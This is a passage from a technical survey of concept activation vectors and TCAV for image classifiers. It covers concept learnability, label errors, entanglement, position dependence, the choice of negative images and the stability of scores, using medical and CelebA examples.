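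Ordinary average precision favours common concepts, because even a random ordering finds them often. Normalization removes this advantage. If a classifier finds a share $r$ of the images with the concept and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, its precision is

$$\frac{\beta r}{\beta r + (1-\beta) f}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of all images that show the concept. Normalization uses the same $\beta$ for everything under comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues set it to 1/365 for scenes and 1/200 for bird species, as if every class and concept were equally rare. This makes the numbers look harsh. A classifier that finds 80% of toilets and wrongly flags 1% of other images has a precision of 90% if a tenth of the images show toilets, but only 18% if one in 365 does.

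Even when compared on these equal terms, concepts did much worse than classes. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scenes. For CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with features such as beak shape, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether classes depend on the few concepts that are easy to learn. For ten random scenes, they looked at the five concepts with the most weight in explanations from interpretable basis decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors. All ten scenes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%). For "water park", the concept roller coaster scored 73.0%, higher than the scene's 38.3%.

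The argument that this undermines an explanation has four premises:

1. To explain "bathroom" by "toilet" is to say that the network detects toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms.
2. A network that does this must detect toilets at least as well as it recognises bathrooms.
3. A linear classifier fitted to a network's activations shows how well the network detects toilets.
4. That classifier detects toilets less well than the network recognises bathrooms.

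If all four hold, the network must recognise bathrooms in some other way, and "toilet" is only a correlate.

The weakest premise is that each concept must be easier to learn than the class, because several unreliable clues can be more reliable when combined. For example, a majority vote of eleven independent clues that are each right 70% of the time is right 92% of the time. A network could recognise bathrooms from toilets, taps, tiles and mirrors while detecting none of them reliably.

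The linear classifier may also underestimate what the network detects. Training the scene classifier adjusted all its layers, whereas the concept classifiers were trained on fixed activations, sometimes with little more than ten positive images. Those activations also came from a different network, trained on ImageNet, although Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they tried one trained on Places365. The activations could also encode a concept in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

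A concept being hard to learn therefore doesn't prove an explanation wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation, but the example of many weak clues suggests that it isn't strictly necessary. Learnability works better as a test of the concept vector. When a classifier barely beats guessing, its vector and the scores based on it are barely better than random.

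This problem can be serious for medical concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the clinical signs of melanoma. With random skin images as negatives, accuracy was only 50% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. With negatives that experts had marked as lacking the sign, it rose to 60% to 75%. Classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80% to 90%. If two layers disagreed about a clinical sign, the most likely reason would be that neither had a usable vector for it. In their experiments on ImageNet and drawn shapes, Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on vectors with at least 90% test accuracy. This largely avoids the problem but also excludes the concepts doctors care about most.

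Rare concepts need larger collections. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive how far a measured AUC can be from its true value when a channel is compared with a concept. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ the share that show the concept. For dogs, with 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.04 in Pascal but 0.14 in ADE20k, even though ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. Yan and colleagues also resample one collection 100 times and list the names a channel receives. This would be the right baseline for the 60 renamed channels, but they applied it to a different network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

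### Wrong and missing labels

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this is unrealistic when each image may need a hundred labels. The paper studies concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then use them to predict the class, so label errors enter the model itself. It proposes training on comparisons between more and less plausible labels, which reduces the effect of wrong ones.

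In TCAV, label errors affect the concept vector but not the network. The effect is easiest to calculate for a difference-of-means vector. Suppose a share $p$ of the positives lack the concept, a share $q$ of the negatives have it, and the errors are random. The expected difference between the two means is $(1-p-q)$ times what it would be with correct labels. The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, and the TCAV score does not depend on length. But the noise does not shrink with the vector. With 20% wrong positives and 10% wrong negatives, the difference falls to 70% of its correct size, and the analyst needs about twice as many images for the same precision.

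Systematic errors are worse because labelling more images doesn't fix them. If annotators overlook small chairs, the vector will point towards "large chair". Two collections labelled differently can then give different vectors even if their images are alike. Some of the difference that Maksudov and colleagues found in the X-ray comparison could come from the labels instead of the images, since most labels in both hospital datasets were extracted automatically from radiologists' reports.

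A concept can also be missing from the collection. Piratla and colleagues point out that nobody can then estimate its importance with confidence, and U-ACE gives such concepts an importance near zero. A reader could easily think this means the network ignores the concept, so the uncertainty has to appear beside the score.

### The limit of 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts an explanation can usefully contain. Three groups saw photographs with explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, a program added up the scores for four possible scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

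| Explanation | Share of concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | does not apply | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the prediction in the last column is the scene that scores highest given the concepts people ticked. With longer lists, people took more time and recognised fewer of the concepts, but predictions hardly got worse. The example pictures did almost as well in less time, and the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation within each group.

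The limit of 32 comes mainly from a separate question about how many concepts participants preferred. They were told how often explanations of each length matched the network, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the study did not find a point at which performance collapses. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists.

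The limit applies to the concepts shown to a reader, and an analyst can test far more. Piratla and colleagues used U-ACE to rank 2,020 concepts for 40 ImageNet classes, each known to have a misleading clue, such as a door in pictures of doormats. The known clue was among the top 10 concepts for 25 classes, the top 25 for 33 and the top 50 for 36. A reader could manage the top 25, but testing only 25 concepts in the first place would probably have left out many of the clues.

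In methods that fit all the concepts together, irrelevant concepts in a large library can distort the results for the others. When Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 animal concepts to an explanation of cars and planes, two older methods ranked the relevant concepts lower and lower. TCAV with random negatives avoids this problem because it fits each concept separately, but as more concepts are tested, more will pass by chance. An analyst who shows only the strongest results should therefore say how many concepts they tested.

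A short list of concepts is a poor basis for comparing layers. The comparison averages over the whole library and nobody has to read it concept by concept, so extra well-learned concepts make the average steadier. Keeping only the concepts that score highest at one layer would also bias the comparison, because some of those scores are high by chance and will be lower at the next layer.

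## Concepts mixed with other concepts or with a place in the image

Even with enough well-labelled images, a concept vector may not exactly match the concept it is named after. A vector fitted to pictures of red objects might also respond to triangles, or respond to red mainly in the left half of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled if it also responds to another concept, and spatially dependent if it responds more strongly to its own concept in one place than in another.

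Both definitions use the dot product of the concept vector with an image's activations, which is larger the further the activations lie in the vector's direction. The vector $v_1$ for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if

$$a_2^{+} \cdot v_1 > a_2^{-} \cdot v_1$$

for every positive image of concept 2, with activations $a_2^{+}$, and every negative image of concept 2, with activations $a_2^{-}$. A vector $v$ is spatially dependent if, for example,

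$$a_{\text{left}} \cdot v > a_{\text{right}} \cdot v$$

for every image with the concept on the left and every image with it on the right. The test for entanglement changes what the picture shows, while the test for spatial dependence keeps the concept and changes its position.

Taken literally, either test can be failed because of a single unusual image. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues compare whole distributions of dot products. The AUC would summarise this comparison in one number, which is 1 for a vector that meets the definition exactly and about 0.5 for one that does not respond to the other concept at all.

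### Red triangles in drawn images

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, their dataset of drawn shapes, to test how entanglement affects TCAV scores. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "striped red triangles". This gives 69 classes, and an image can belong to several.

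With so many classes, the network can be accurate only if it uses colour, shape and texture and connects them to the right object. If it ignored texture, it would confuse striped triangles with spotted ones. It would also make mistakes if it only checked for stripes somewhere in the picture, for example when a striped square appeared next to a plain triangle. For the class "striped triangles", the concepts "stripes" and "triangle" should score high, and all others should score low or no differently from chance.

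Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on versions of the dataset that differ only in how red and triangles go together.

| Rule for the objects | Cosine similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
| Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to that of two vectors for the same concept |

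When all combinations were equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high for "striped triangles" across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. Yet the network did not seem to need red to recognize striped triangles. It missed none of the 2,374 test images, out of 5,000, that contained them, although triangles in this version could also be green or blue. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for "red" is misleading and comes from the overlap between the vectors.

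They are probably right, but perfect recognition doesn't prove it. When every red object is a triangle, a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise green and blue triangles. Recolouring a striped triangle and measuring the change in the logit would be a more direct test.

The experiment also leaves open whether the overlap comes from the network or from the probe images. In a version of the dataset where only triangles can be red, the positive images for "red" show only red triangles. Even a network that kept colour and shape completely separate would then give a "red" vector that points partly towards "triangle".

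### How other concepts get into a vector

A simple model shows how probe images cause this mixing. Suppose each concept $j$ shifts the activations by a fixed amount $d_j$, whatever else is in the picture. The difference-of-means vector is then

$$v = \sum_j \big(p_j^{+} - p_j^{-}\big)\, d_j$$

where $p_j^{+}$ is the share of positive images that show concept $j$ and $p_j^{-}$ is the share of negative images that do. As an invented example, suppose all the positives and none of the negatives show a necktie, while 40% of the positives and 10% of the negatives show a beard. The "necktie" vector then contains the whole necktie shift plus 0.3 times the beard shift.

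The same formula explains why concepts that exclude each other get opposed vectors. If objects are equally often red, green or blue, a third of the objects in random images are blue, but none of those in the "red" positives are. The "red" vector therefore contains minus one third of the blue shift and minus one third of the green shift. As Nicolson and colleagues point out, "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". A high score for "red" could mean that red makes the class more likely, or that blue and green make it less likely.

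If the shifts for $k$ colours are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between any two of the colour vectors is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues, who fitted classifiers instead of taking differences of means, also found weaker opposition in a version of Elements with more colours and shapes.

Concepts in photographs usually overlap, and the overlaps can be hard to predict. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the concept vectors most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" is among them because many of the hedge photographs include a path or road. A high "hedge" score for a street scene could therefore be due to the pavement.

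High accuracy does not rule out this kind of mixing. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier for each of 148 kinds of object in Broden. For each object, they collected 50 pictures that the classifier had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second classifier with those pictures as positives. The second classifiers had no examples of the object to learn from, but they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the originals.

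The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that much of the original vector is spurious. However, part of that similarity comes from the method, because the original classifier selected the pictures. A new vector fitted to the images that score highest along any direction, even a random one, would tend to point in a similar direction. The experiment shows that a vector can pass an accuracy test without being learned from the object itself, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary vector is spurious.

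### Vectors tied to a place in the image

At a convolutional layer, a concept vector has an entry for every channel at every position in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues put these entries back into the grid and measure the length of the vector's part at each position:

$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{h,w,d}^2}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the row and column, and $d$ indexes the channels. They call these lengths spatial norms. An image's sensitivity is a sum over all positions, so a position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

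For "striped" on ImageNet, the norms of a single vector varied across the image, in a pattern that depended on the negative images. Averaged over many vectors, the norms were even. When Nicolson and colleagues restricted where the concept could appear, by drawing Elements objects on one side of the image or greying out part of a photograph, the averages also became uneven and were highest roughly where the concept appeared.

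Vectors like these can test whether a network is translation invariant, meaning that it treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" and "triangle on the right" often did not differ significantly from the null score. The network is therefore not translation invariant for these concepts. This is expected because the class itself depends on position, but it shows that the method can detect a known dependence.

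Nicolson and colleagues also found examples of concept scores that depend on position in ImageNet, whose classes are not defined by position. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the null score in one part of the image and below it in another. The researchers chose these examples to show that the effect exists, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

A vector can also depend on position without anyone intending it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. They suspect that the network can encode position because convolutional layers add padding around the edge of the image.

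Their remedy is to sum each channel over all positions before fitting the vector. The vector then has one weight per channel, so it can't weight a corner more heavily than the rest of the image. These pooled vectors were much less likely to show the corner pattern. For "dog", they also gave smaller peaks in the TCAV scores of other animals, such as primates. Pooling would be a mistake for a concept that depends on position, such as dark corners in a skin image.

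A concept's position in the image can also make layers disagree. In a ResNet-50, only average pooling and the linear classifier follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every position. The location of the vector's entries in the grid therefore doesn't affect the score. At earlier layers the gradient can vary across the grid, so a vector fitted to stripes on the left may get a different score from one fitted to stripes everywhere.

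### Keeping correlated concepts apart

The most direct way to prevent entanglement is to make the other concepts equally common among the positives and the negatives, which makes their weights in the formula above zero. For "necktie", both sets would contain the same share of bearded faces. For a confounder, a feature that is correlated with the class but doesn't define it, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the probe images from one class. Otherwise the vector may also pick up the features that do define the class.

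Ideally, the probe images come in pairs that differ only in the concept. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of computing concept vectors and found that which kind works best also depends on whether such pairs exist. The first comparison used CelebA, whose attributes are correlated. Each concept's highest cosine similarity to any other concept, averaged over 39 concepts, was 0.82 for difference-of-means vectors but only 0.17 for vectors from a linear classifier.

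They also removed each concept's direction from the representations of faces that did not have the concept, which ideally should change nothing. This changed the accuracy of a male-or-female classifier by about 15 percentage points on average with difference-of-means vectors, but by only 0.02 points with the linear classifier's vectors.

The ranking reversed for pairs of ImageNet pictures that differed only in a watermark. The watermark lowered a network's accuracy, and Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to restore it by removing the watermark's direction. In two tests, 11% and 19% of the accuracy loss remained after they removed the difference-of-means vector, compared with 39% and 69% for the linear classifier's vector. A difference of means also captures whatever varies with the concept, which is a problem when attributes are correlated, but nothing else varied in these pairs. This fits Pahde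 and colleagues' finding that difference-of-means vectors come closer to the true direction when researchers have added the concept themselves.

When suitable pairs aren't available, a similarity matrix can help reveal entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues list the average cosine similarity between the vectors for every two concepts. The diagonal compares vectors for the same concept and, as with the X-ray vectors, the other values should be judged against it. In a matrix for melanoma signs, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) gives a similarity of 0.14 between irregular streaks and an irregular pigment network, about half the 0.29 between vectors for the same sign. A matrix can't reveal an overlap with a concept missing from the library.

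Analysts can also separate vectors after fitting them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the vectors together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how badly the vectors fit their concept images. Each row of $C$ is one concept vector of length 1, so $CC^{\top}$ is the similarity matrix. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ sets the diagonal to zero, and the second term adds up the squares of the remaining similarities. $\alpha$ sets how strongly to penalise them. A variant gives chosen pairs of concepts more weight.

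On CelebA, this made the vectors almost perpendicular while the average AUC fell only slightly. The change in AUC varied by concept, with the largest rise for "pale skin" and the largest fall for "young". In an image generator, moving along the original "necktie" vector also added a mustache and eyeglasses to a face, but the adjusted vector added only the necktie. If $\alpha$ is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer detect their concepts.

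Erogullari and colleagues worked with the last convolutional layer of each network, so their results do not show whether separating the vectors would make TCAV scores at different layers agree more.

### Concepts that belong together

A penalty on similarity discourages all overlap between concepts, even when the concepts are related. Nicolson and colleagues say that "sky" and "blue", for example, should not be treated as independent, because the sky is often blue. A "sky" vector forced to be perpendicular to "blue" would no longer represent typical skies and might mainly detect clouds. The drop for "young" may have a similar cause, since grey hair and baldness are part of what makes a face look older.

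Whether to separate two concepts depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether skies matter to the class "airliner" should keep blue as part of the sky concept. An analyst who suspects that any blue background would have the same effect needs to separate sky from blue, preferably with pictures of grey skies and blue walls. The formal definition of entanglement can't replace these pictures, because even a pure "blue" vector will respond to most photographs of the sky, since they contain blue.

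*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in statistical terms. The method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains. If two concepts vary together, the data can't show how to divide the variation they both explain, so ICON assigns it to whichever concept contributes more strongly.

This rule prevents many false positives. Rane and colleagues simulated concepts that had no influence on the network and raised their correlation with influential concepts from 0 to 0.6. The apparent importance of the uninfluential concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12 when measured with ordinary linear classifiers, but by a factor of at most 1.2 when measured with ICON. However, the rule can also make ICON understate a real influence that overlaps with a stronger one.

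### Confounds that only some layers encode

Rane and colleagues also show that a network can encode a confound in its early layers and discard it later. They trained one skin cancer classifier on pictures without a microscope lens, and another with the lens added to 40% of the melanoma pictures. On test images that included the lens, the early layers of both networks encoded it. The first network had filtered out the lens by four layers before the logits, but in the second it remained all the way to the logits.

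This can make layers appear to disagree about a concept. Suppose an analyst tests "streaks" in the network trained without the lens, using positive images that often contain a lens. At an early layer, the classifier can separate the images by the lens, so the vector may point mostly towards it. A late layer no longer represents the lens, so the classifier has to use the streaks. If streaks matter to the network, the late score will be high. The early score may be close to 0.5, because it mostly measures the effect of the lens, which the network ignores.

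The scores can even be opposite if the network uses the confound and later merges it with other features, so that a linear classifier can no longer detect it. Suppose that in every image, a step towards the concept raises the logit by 1 and an equal step towards the confound lowers it by 1. If the first component of each vector is the concept and the second is the confound, an early vector of (0.6, 0.8) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and therefore a score of 0. A later vector of (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 1 and a score of 1.

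Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues may have seen something similar in a ResNet-50. At most layers, "dog" vectors gave clearly higher scores for dog breeds than for other classes, but at several late layers they did not. The researchers suspect that the vectors at those late layers did not represent "dog" well, since concepts usually become easier to separate in later layers.

An analyst can check for this by repeating the entanglement test at every layer, with pairs of images that differ only in the suspected confound. If the concept vector responds to the confound only at the layer with the odd score, the next step is to balance the probe images and refit the vectors.

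## Choosing the negative images and the number of images

A concept vector encodes a contrast between two sets of images, so its meaning depends partly on the negatives. A difference-of-means vector, for example, runs from the mean activation of the negatives to the mean activation of the concept images. If the analyst keeps the same striped pictures but changes the negatives, the vector's direction can change. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that this dependence can be strong and that earlier research largely overlooked it, although the choice of negatives is often rather arbitrary.

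Lee and colleagues describe a method that averages the activations of the positive images alone. This gives the same vector as choosing negative images whose activations are all zero. The average for striped images, for example, also includes everything they share with ordinary photographs, so the vectors for unrelated concepts will tend to be similar.

### What the negatives do to the meaning of a score

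| Negative images | What a high score for "striped" means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | Moving from an average photograph towards the striped pictures favours the class | The striped pictures may differ in other ways, for example by being close-ups |
| Images labelled as lacking stripes | Moving from unstriped to striped pictures of the same kind favours the class | Labels are scarce, and other features may vary with stripes |
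| Images of the library's other concepts | Stripes favour the class more than the other concepts do on average | The score can change when the library changes |
| Images of one opposed concept, such as dots | Stripes favour the class more than dots do | The score doesn't show whether either concept matters by itself |

Some random images used as negatives will contain the concept. If the random images come from the same collection as the labelled ones, this has little effect on the direction of a difference-of-means vector. It mainly makes the vector shorter, as randomly mislabelled negatives would. The choice between random and labelled negatives matters more when the random images come from a different collection, because the vector then also includes the difference between the collections.

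Using the library's other concepts as negatives needs no extra images. *ConEx* (2026), which describes a method for mapping where concepts appear in a picture, builds its vectors this way. Aslam and colleagues did the same for the ten drawn shapes in SCDB. For each shape, they sampled 30 negative sets of 200 images from the other nine.

This choice ties the concepts together. Let $m_i$ be the mean activation for shape $i$ and $\bar{m}$ the average over all ten shapes. If the other nine shapes contribute equally to the negatives, the difference-of-means vector is

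$$v_i = m_i - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j \neq i} m_j = \frac{10}{9}\,(m_i - \bar{m})$$

The ten vectors add to zero, so an image's sensitivities along them do too. Apart from sampling error, the ten shapes therefore can't all have a positive sensitivity for the same image, even if adding any one of them to a blank picture would raise the logit. Adding an eleventh shape to the library would change all ten vectors. Two analysts with the same pictures of "cross" could get different scores for it because they tested it alongside different shapes.

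Using a single opposed concept as the negative gives a relative concept vector. Kim and colleagues suggest this for closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary vectors overlap. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the relative vector as pointing from the activations of one concept to those of the other. When the vectors are differences of means, the relative vector equals the first concept's ordinary vector minus the second's, provided both ordinary vectors use the same random negatives.

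Suppose every zebra image has a sensitivity of 0.2 to "striped" and 0.5 to "dotted" when the negatives are random photographs. The sensitivity to "striped rather than dotted" is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. "Striped" therefore scores 1 against random photographs and 0 against dotted ones, and both scores are correct. Reversing the comparison gives no new information, because "dotted rather than striped" has the opposite sensitivity for every image.

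The mix of classes in the probe images can also affect the contrast. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), which proposes a variant of TCAV, recommends drawing the same number of concept images from each class. When a concept has several possible image sets, it recommends choosing the one whose null scores vary least, because real effects are then easier to detect. That rule favours sets that give stable results, but these sets may not represent the concept well.

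An experiment in *α-TCAV* shows why class balance matters. Schnoor and colleagues used bird photographs from CUB to compute two reference vectors for each of ten attributes. The first compared all birds that had the attribute with all those that lacked it. The second made the same comparison within each species and averaged the results, which reduces the influence of species that often have the attribute. The share of images with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the two references.

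### Neckties and blond hair

In the CelebA test, the choice of negative images affects what an analyst can conclude. Aslam and colleagues produced the "necktie" vector that scored close to 1 for the non-blond class by comparing faces with and without neckties.

Moving towards "necktie" raises the non-blond logit. Because the negatives were faces without neckties, moving the opposite way means moving towards "no necktie", which lowers the logit. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the absence of a necktie counts against the non-blond class, as they expected from the correlation in the data.

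If the negatives were random photographs of streets, food and animals, the same score would be much weaker evidence about neckties. The positives would differ from the negatives in having faces, hair and shoulders as well as neckties, and any of these might raise the logit. The opposite direction would lead towards streets and food, so we could learn nothing from the score about a person without a necktie.

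Even the better contrast doesn't isolate neckties. People who wear them are more often men, usually with short hair and a suit jacket, so part of the vector probably represents those features. Aslam and colleagues treat the high score as evidence that the vector points in the right direction, but a vector for "man" might well have passed the same test. Comparing men in suits with and without neckties would be a stricter check.

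### The melanoma case

Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative images could undermine a whole analysis. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions, and it reached a validation AUC of 0.91. They then tested the clinical signs from Derm7pt and three possible shortcuts (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), fitting 30 vectors for each concept with different draws of negatives.

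The classifiers for clinical signs discussed earlier did little better than guessing when the negatives were random images, and somewhat better when the negatives were images that experts had labelled "absent" for the sign. Having fewer mislabelled negatives may explain part of the improvement. If 30% of the random images showed the sign, even a perfect detector would have a measured accuracy of only 85% in a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

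With either kind of negative image, many clinical signs had consistent TCAV scores across layers, and irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The three shortcuts often had no significant effect. A reader could easily have concluded from these results that the network reasons much as doctors do.

Nicolson and colleagues expected opposite signs, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), to have vectors pointing in opposite directions, or at least less similar vectors than other pairs. With the "absent" negatives, opposite signs were often the most similar, which gave a reason to doubt these vectors. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular structures, and zero or negative similarity to all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

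Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives are responsible. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that, compared with images without vessels, regular vessels shift the activations by $p + r$ and irregular ones by $p - r$. Here $p$ is the effect of any visible vessels, $r$ is the effect of their regularity, and the two are at right angles. The cosine similarity between the vectors is then

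$$\frac{\lVert p \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert p \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2}$$

This is positive whenever the presence of vessels affects the activations more than their regularity does. Both vectors would then mostly represent "visible vessels". Some similarity is reasonable, since both signs involve vessels, but a high score for "irregular vascular structures" would not be evidence that irregularity matters. A relative vector from regular to irregular vessels would cancel $p$ and leave only the difference in regularity.

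Nicolson and colleagues trust neither set of clinical vectors. The vectors made with random negatives barely detect the signs, and those made with "absent" negatives don't seem to represent the signs they are named after. The consistent scores across layers don't make either set more trustworthy, because the same flawed contrast can produce the same result at every layer.

The similarity problem could be wider in the skin-lesion library of Aslam and colleagues. They pooled the images labelled "absent" for the various signs into one negative set for all eight concepts. An image without streaks can still have an irregular pigment network, so some negatives may show the concept under test. All eight vectors are also computed against the same negative set, which makes them less independent than eight separate tests would be.

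The shortcuts in the study by Nicolson and colleagues were easier to detect, but in the earlier layers, the spatial norms of the dark-border vector were high only at the top of the image, as if the vector represented dark borders only there. Nicolson and colleagues therefore randomly flipped the probe images horizontally and vertically and refitted the vectors. The norms changed only slightly, but accuracy rose for all three shortcuts, and their scores became significant at more layers.

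Even after this correction, the layers disagreed about rulers. The score was above the null score at layer 3.4, which suggests that rulers make a melanoma prediction more likely, but below it at layer 4.2, which suggests the opposite. The vectors' accuracy differed by less than 1% between these layers, so it gave no reason to prefer either result. Nicolson and colleagues draw no conclusion about rulers and find only weak evidence that dark corners matter.

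Layer 4.2 is the last block before average pooling, so every image has the same gradient there and each vector scores 0 or 1. The mean score is therefore the share of the 30 fitted vectors that pointed towards melanoma. If the sensitivity to rulers was close to zero, small differences between the negative sets could have determined the result.

### How the vector varies with the number of images

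Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) gave an early report, in *Adversarial TCAV*, of how much the choice of negative images can matter. They fitted a "tail" vector in VGG16 with 50 random seeds, each producing different negatives, and used it to retrieve pictures of cats. Depending on the seed, the vector found between 18% and 86% of them, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

Soni and colleagues reduced the standard deviation to 6.4 points by averaging several fits and altering the images slightly to move the positives and negatives further apart. The alterations also raise the network's output for the class it predicts, so the more stable vector may contain some evidence for a class as well as for the concept.

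Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly this variation should shrink. Their main theorem keeps the positive images fixed and lets the number of random images, $N$, grow, because random images are much easier to get. It applies to vectors from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. If $\beta_N$ is the vector fitted with $N$ random images, then

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \xrightarrow{D} \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

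As the number of random images, $N$, grows, the vector approaches a limit, $\beta_\infty$. Its error, multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$. The variance summed over the vector's entries therefore falls in proportion to $1/N$. Using ten times as many random images cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for difference-of-means vectors and support vector machines.

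The theorem assumes that random images surround the average concept image on all sides in the space of activations, that extreme activations are rare, and that the classifier's offset adjusts to the growing imbalance. It also assumes that the vector converges, so it gives the speed of convergence but does not prove that convergence happens. Wenkmann and Garreau checked convergence in experiments.

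Adding images brings the vector closer to a limit set by the positives and the source of the negatives, but that limit may be the wrong direction. In the bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues, some scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference as the number of images rose. The random error shrank, which made the systematic difference between the two contrasts easier to see.

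To test the theorem, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of random images, $N$, from 10 to 300, fitted 50 vectors at each size and repeated the procedure ten times. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at an intermediate stage of a ResNet-50, the variance followed the curve $7.71/N + 0.10$. On this curve, going from 10 to 100 images cuts the variance by 80%, but going from 100 to 300 cuts the remainder by only 29%, because the 0.10 term doesn't depend on $N$.

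The constant may come from randomness in training the classifier, because it was only about 0.01 for difference-of-means vectors, which need no training. A later stage of the network had a different curve, so the same number of images can give different precision at different layers.

### Why the score can remain unstable

The TCAV score improved less than the vector did. In the curve Wenkmann and Garreau fitted at the same stage, the score's standard deviation between runs fell from 0.073 with 10 random images to 0.042 with 100, and then only to 0.038 with 300. They attribute this largely to borderline images, whose sensitivities are close to zero.

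Schnoor and colleagues explain the effect with a model of a single image. They treat its measured sensitivity as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of images used to fit the vector. TCAV converts this number into a vote, which is 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. The probability of a positive vote is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

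where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The variance of the vote is $P(1-P)$. If the concept is neutral for this image, $\mu$ is zero and $P$ is one half whatever the value of $N$. The variance stays at 1/4, the highest possible for a number between 0 and 1. The measured sensitivity gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains as unpredictable as a coin toss.

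For a weak effect, the vote stabilizes slowly as the number of images grows. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.05, the vote is positive 69% of the time with 100 images, 84% with 400 and 94% with 1,000. Averaging over many zebra images doesn't remove the problem, because they all share one concept vector and borderline images can change sign together. At the penultimate layer, all the zebra images change sign at once, and the score jumps between 0 and 1.

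Borderline images may explain only part of the instability in the scores. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the methods whose vectors kept more variance at large $N$ also had score variance that levelled off at a higher value, so some of the instability probably comes from randomness that remains in the vectors.

α-TCAV replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. Schnoor and colleagues divide each image's sensitivity $S_i$ by its standard deviation between fits, $\tau_i$, and average the result over the $m$ images of the class:

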